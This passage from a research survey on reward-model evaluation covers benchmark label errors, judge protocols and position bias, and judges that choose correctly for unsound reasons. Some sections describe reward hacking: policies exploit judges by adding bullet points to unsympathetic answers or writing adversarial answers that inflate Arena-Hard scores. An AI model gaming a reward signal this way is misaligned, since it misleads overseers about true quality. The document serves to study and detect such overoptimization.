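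The audit flagged 32% of RM-Bench's labels in chat, 12% in code, 3% in mathematics and 5% in safety. If all the flags are right and the four subjects count equally, a judge that always picked the better answer would score about 87%. On the hard comparisons, V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 86.5% and the 40M version scores 93.5%. Under those assumptions, the 40M version must agree with many of the flagged labels.

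The flags in RewardBench 2's Focus domain are a reason for caution. The indicator flagged 42 items there, but Skywork's 2024 8-billion-parameter model got only about 19 of the domain's 495 prompts wrong, so it agreed with more than half of the flagged labels. Several reward models from other developers have similar Focus scores. Either all these models share the test builders' habits in this domain, or some of the flagged labels are right and the general chat models are mistaken.

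Agreement with wrong labels can explain only a small part of the V2 model's lead. The audit flags about 10% of RM-Bench's labels on average across subjects and difficulty levels, so matching 78% of them instead of 38% adds roughly 4 points to the score, while the lead over INF-ORM is 17 points. But leaked items would also have raised agreement with correct labels, and the audit cannot separate that effect from good judgment.

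### Wrong labels in the HH-RLHF test set

HH-RLHF, the oldest of the test sets for helpfulness and safety, has had an audit of its own. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, look for labels that conflict with those of similar conversations. They show a language model a conversation with both replies and record the probability it gives to the reply that people chose. Then they add a similar labelled pair to the prompt as an example and compute

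shift = log(probability with the example) − log(probability without it).

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the shift is −1.1, which suggests that the two labels follow different standards. A large positive shift can also reveal an error, because it tends to occur where the model initially gave the label a low probability. Song and colleagues averaged the shifts over 15 similar pairs and selected the 450 most unusual of the 8,552 test pairs.

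Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each selected pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and found 191 wrong labels in total. In one mislabeled pair, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether they can drive. The chosen reply suggests trying to drive first as a test, and the rejected reply recommends a bus or an Uber, so a reward model loses a point for preferring the safer reply.

The count of 191 depends heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick reviewed the same comparisons, and any two of the three models agreed on 60 to 68% of them. Each model found an error in between 25 and 38% of comparisons, so two models judging independently at those rates would agree 53 to 57% of the time. All three agreed on 48% of comparisons, against 33% expected by chance, but only 38 labels were judged wrong by all three. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to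 different standards for calling a label wrong.

The figure of 191 is also not an estimate of all the errors in the test set. Gemini rejected the labels of 31.5% of the selected pairs, but also 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. At the 18.4% rate, it would reject about 1,600 labels in the full test set, though many of those would probably be matters of taste.

Correcting the 191 labels barely changes the scores. A policy trained with DPO on the original data was 68.5% accurate before Song and colleagues repaired the test set and 69.2% accurate afterwards. Repairing the training data as well raised this to 69.8%, a gain close to one standard error. The repairs therefore matter more for individual cases, such as the drunk driver, than for the average.

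### What happens when a tenth of the labels are reversed

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the HH-RLHF training labels to see whether accuracy would reveal the damage. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the resulting data and tested them all on the original test set. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Each score had a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a developer comparing two models could easily overlook such a drop.

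Accuracy's low sensitivity to wrong labels follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowers that share to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The ideal gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. Random swaps reverse the order only when they affect more than half of the labels.

The average score gap between chosen and rejected replies shrank much faster than accuracy. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model reversed its choice on 11% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Roughly 6% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

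Real labelling errors are probably most common in close pairs, and Wu found that errors in those pairs do the most damage. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. In a separate experiment, 50 people judged HH-RLHF pairs and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

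Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the undamaged model. The more labels he had swapped, the less the chosen answers beat a random pick, and at 50% they were no better. The damaged models' own scores still rose with every increase in the number of answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

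## Generative reward models with equal scores and different training results

Most generative reward models explain their choices, so developers can check both the choices and the reasons. In 2026, several research groups compared those reasons with human or reference explanations. They found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in their reasons, and that the policies trained with them can also differ widely.

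### Chat models and trained judges as baselines

When Meta tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2023, few comparisons of reward models included a general chat model. Most now do, because a developer only has to write a prompt to use one as a judge. *RightDiff* (2026) compares its own judge with prompted chat models, scalar reward models, and generative models trained specifically for judging. According to *RightDiff*, chat models apply broad knowledge but follow no set procedure, so a response's style easily affects their judgments.

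The choice of baseline matters most for safety. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 91.7% for GPT-4o on RM-Bench's safety pairs and 64.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Trained judges vary as much, with RubricARM-Qwen3-8B, which writes criteria before it judges, scoring 90.8% on RewardBench's Chat section and 59.3% on Safety. The chat models in both papers date from 2024, so beating them is weak evidence that a judge is better than a current chat model.

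### How the protocol changes the score

The same chat model can be a strong or a weak baseline, depending on how the developer asks for the verdict. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) reports results for two 8-billion-parameter models under several protocols. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of those protocols.

| Protocol | Qwen3-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | Llama-3.1-8B, HH-RLHF |
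|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice, both answer orders | 81.9 | 75.2 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 60.1 | 56.8 |
| Written reasoning, then choice | 82.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 37.4 | 59.6 | 53.3 |
| Written criteria | 40.7 | 66.7 | 31.3 | 24.8 | 51.9 | 50.5 |
| Scores, then choice | 42.3 | 68.9 | 36.6 | 34.1 | 49.1 | 52.8 |

Having the models write out their reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on JudgeBench by 8 points but lowered Llama's by 12. Some scores are far below 50%, probably because a missing or inconsistent verdict counts as an error. With written reasoning, the share of pairs that received a usable verdict fell as low as 74.8%. A developer who ran the Qwen3-8B baseline with the wrong protocol could beat it on RewardBench by 40 points without having a good reward model.

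Answer order also affects a judge's verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that judges' bias towards one position is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. The usual check is to swap the answers and see whether the verdict changes. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% if it sees each pair once in random order, but 0% if it has to be right in both orders.

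### Rating answers to one prompt

A judge can also rate each answer separately, which needs only N ratings for best-of-N. In March 2026, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four answers to each. GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which looks acceptable. Landesberg then measured how much the ratings helped in choosing an answer:

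recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick).

Recovery was only 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, when guessing would succeed on about 25%.

Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 and the reference both scored those answers low, but that doesn't help to choose among four answers to the same prompt. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so 67% of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties.

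Pairwise accuracy is less prone to this problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Meta's check of Llama 2's reward scores against seven-point human ratings was more prone to it because it pooled answers to many prompts. Easy comparisons can mislead under either method. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at distinguishing the original four.

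Asking GPT-5 to choose between two answers worked better than comparing its separate ratings of them. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though the pairs include 500 easy ones that inflate recovery. In a stricter test that used four answers per prompt and counted the tokens used, comparing every pair did worse than rating each answer separately.

Other judges had the same weakness to different degrees. On a shared set of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier dataset, and they are only a proxy for real quality.

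### Generative and scalar models by size

A small scalar model can be as accurate as a large judge. On RMGAP, which tests whether models can match style to the prompt, Zhou and Li compared the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B with a judge, the chat model Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters. The judge's pairwise accuracy, 69.77%, was practically the same as the scalar model's. The scalar model's rankings were far more stable when the prompt was paraphrased, with a consistency of 57.95% against the judge's 16.34%.

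Generative models seem to score higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The table combines scores listed in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) with those that Skywork's developers published for their V2 models.

| Model | Type | Parameters (billions) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | scalar | 8 | 70.1 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (2024) | scalar | 27 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
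| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | scalar | 8 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | scalar | 8 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RewardAnything-8B | generative | 8 | 83.1 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B | generative | 14 | 81.5 | 78.1 |
| RM-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | generative | 32 | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| RRM-32B | generative | 32 | 73.1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained by Wang and colleagues | generative | 30 | 87.1 | 82.0 |

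Wang and colleagues include only the two scalar models from 2024 in their comparison, which makes the generative models' lead look larger than it is. The best V2 model scores higher than every generative model in the table on RM-Bench and 2 points lower than the best one on JudgeBench, though its scores are uncertain because it tends to agree with wrong labels.

A fairer comparison holds the training data and starting model constant. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one scalar and one generative reward model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same preference pairs. The generative model ranked answers clearly better on both benchmarks, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used the two models for reinforcement learning.

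*RRC* attributes the problem to how developers convert a judge's verdict into a reward. The usual reward is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, its verdict is nearly determined, so this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 and hardly distinguishes a slightly better answer from a much better one. *RRC* instead has the judge compare several of the policy's answers and rewards each for its number of wins. This raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%.

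### Two judges with the same accuracy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of models with equal scores and different training results. It compares Qwen3-14B, a general chat model, with RRM-32B, a judge trained to reason before choosing. "Unsound reasons" is the share of correct choices whose explanation did not match a reference explanation. All figures are percentages.

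| Test set | Qwen3-14B, accuracy | RRM-32B, accuracy | Qwen3-14B, unsound reasons | RRM-32B, unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The RewardBench 2 figures cannot be compared with the leaderboard's, because Lai and colleagues split each set of four answers into three pairs and left out the Ties subset.

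They then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The judge compared every new answer with one from another model, and the policy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An answer much longer than the reference also received −1. The reward rose steadily with both judges. Average performance on eight outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues plot this collapse but don't give the final score as a number. Their published correlations imply a score of about 55 for the policy trained with RRM-32B. That is roughly 1 point above the untrained policy, which scored 53.9, and 4 points below the policy trained with Qwen3-14B, which scored 59.1.

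Their explanation is that a judge can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In one example, a user froze during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. A judge that picks the first answer for its bullet points matches the label. But during training, the policy can earn the same reward by adding bullet points to an unsympathetic answer.

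### How the F-Score checks the reasons

The F-Score counts a pair only if the judge picks the right answer and gives a sound reason:

F-Score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices with unsound reasons).

On HelpSteer3, this gives 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% for RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro decides whether a reason is sound by extracting the decisive points, such as a factual error, from the reference explanation and checking whether the judge identified them.

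Lai and colleagues correlated both measures with the average performance of policies trained with each of seven judges. The last two columns leave out RRM-32B and are calculated from the published scores for the other six.

| Test set | Accuracy, seven judges | F-Score, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
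| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Accuracy looks like a poor predictor mainly because of RRM-32B. Without that model, the F-Score still does better on all three test sets, but its lead on HelpSteer3 shrinks from 0.58 to 0.09. The 95% interval around 0.947 is also wide, from about 0.7 to 0.99, because there are only seven judges.

The sample favours the F-Score in other ways. Lai and colleagues proposed the metric and trained four of the seven judges. They trained two of those four with a reward for exactly what the F-Score measures. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations. For RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes, it was given the label and prompted to justify it, so a wrong label would come with a made-up reason. On 53 HelpSteer3 examples, its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90,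 where 1 is perfect).

The better evidence comes from two 8-billion-parameter judges that differ only in their training reward. One was rewarded for making the right choice, and the other only if it also gave a sound reason. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points on all three test sets, but the second judge's F-Score was 4 to 8 points higher. The policy trained with the second judge averaged 59.7, compared with 57.6 for the policy trained with the first. Label-only training had raised the first judge's RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%, but its policy did no better than a policy trained with the original Qwen3-8B as judge, which averaged 58.1. These are single training runs, and none of the eight outside tests measures safety.

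### Whether written reasoning helps in training

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some to reason first and others to answer with a single letter. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the judges labelled new pairs throughout DPO training, the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

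With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat its later version about 85% of the time. With an answer-only judge of the same size, the policy's rating peaked at 961.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A larger answer-only judge trained on Reddit votes produced the ratings, and it may share biases with the smaller answer-only judges. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

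*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the reverse result. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges severely exploited the judges' errors, while those trained with reasoning judges did well under the gold judge. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored above 86% on Arena-Hard v2 by learning to write adversarial answers, which a judge rates higher than their quality warrants. A high score from an LLM judge after training can therefore be another sign of overoptimization. Arena-Hard v2 is also one of the eight tests in *R-Align*.

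### Training judges on their reasons

A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by luck, so a correct choice is weak evidence that its reasoning is sound. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators on HelpSteer3. They found flawed critiques behind correct choices in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a trained judge with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

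Rewarding a judge only for its choice between two answers can make its reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that such training raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other from 18% to 62%. A judge also rewarded for matching human reasons almost never did this. A policy trained with that judge scored 69.1% on Arena-Hard v2's creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the judge rewarded only for its choice.

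In November 2026, Chen and colleagues split the evaluation into steps. Their judge, STEP-GRM, writes a list of criteria, picks the better answer on each one, and then makes a final choice. A second model checks each of these decisions without seeing the final choice, so STEP-GRM isn't rewarded merely for marking the answer it chooses as better on every criterion. During training, reference criteria also guide what it writes. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3 in percent.

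| Training | Final choice | Match with human criteria | Correct decisions on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Reward for the final choice only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Label-only training improved the final choice but worsened both intermediate steps, while STEP-GRM improved all three. Chen and colleagues then used different reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. Its average win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.8% with the 8-billion-parameter STEP-GRM and to 47.1% with a Skywork scalar model. They did not test a label-only version of their judge in this comparison, so the gain may not come from supervising the steps.

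All these methods need something to check the reasons against. *DUAL RM* objects that every checker needs a checker of its own, which keeps developers dependent on costly human annotation. It proposes judging a critique by its effect on the quality of answers instead. A small test of 49 critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives this objection some support. Without a human critique for reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% of them correctly and GPT-5 mini 49%. When given the main points of a human critique, they judged 92% and 86% correctly.
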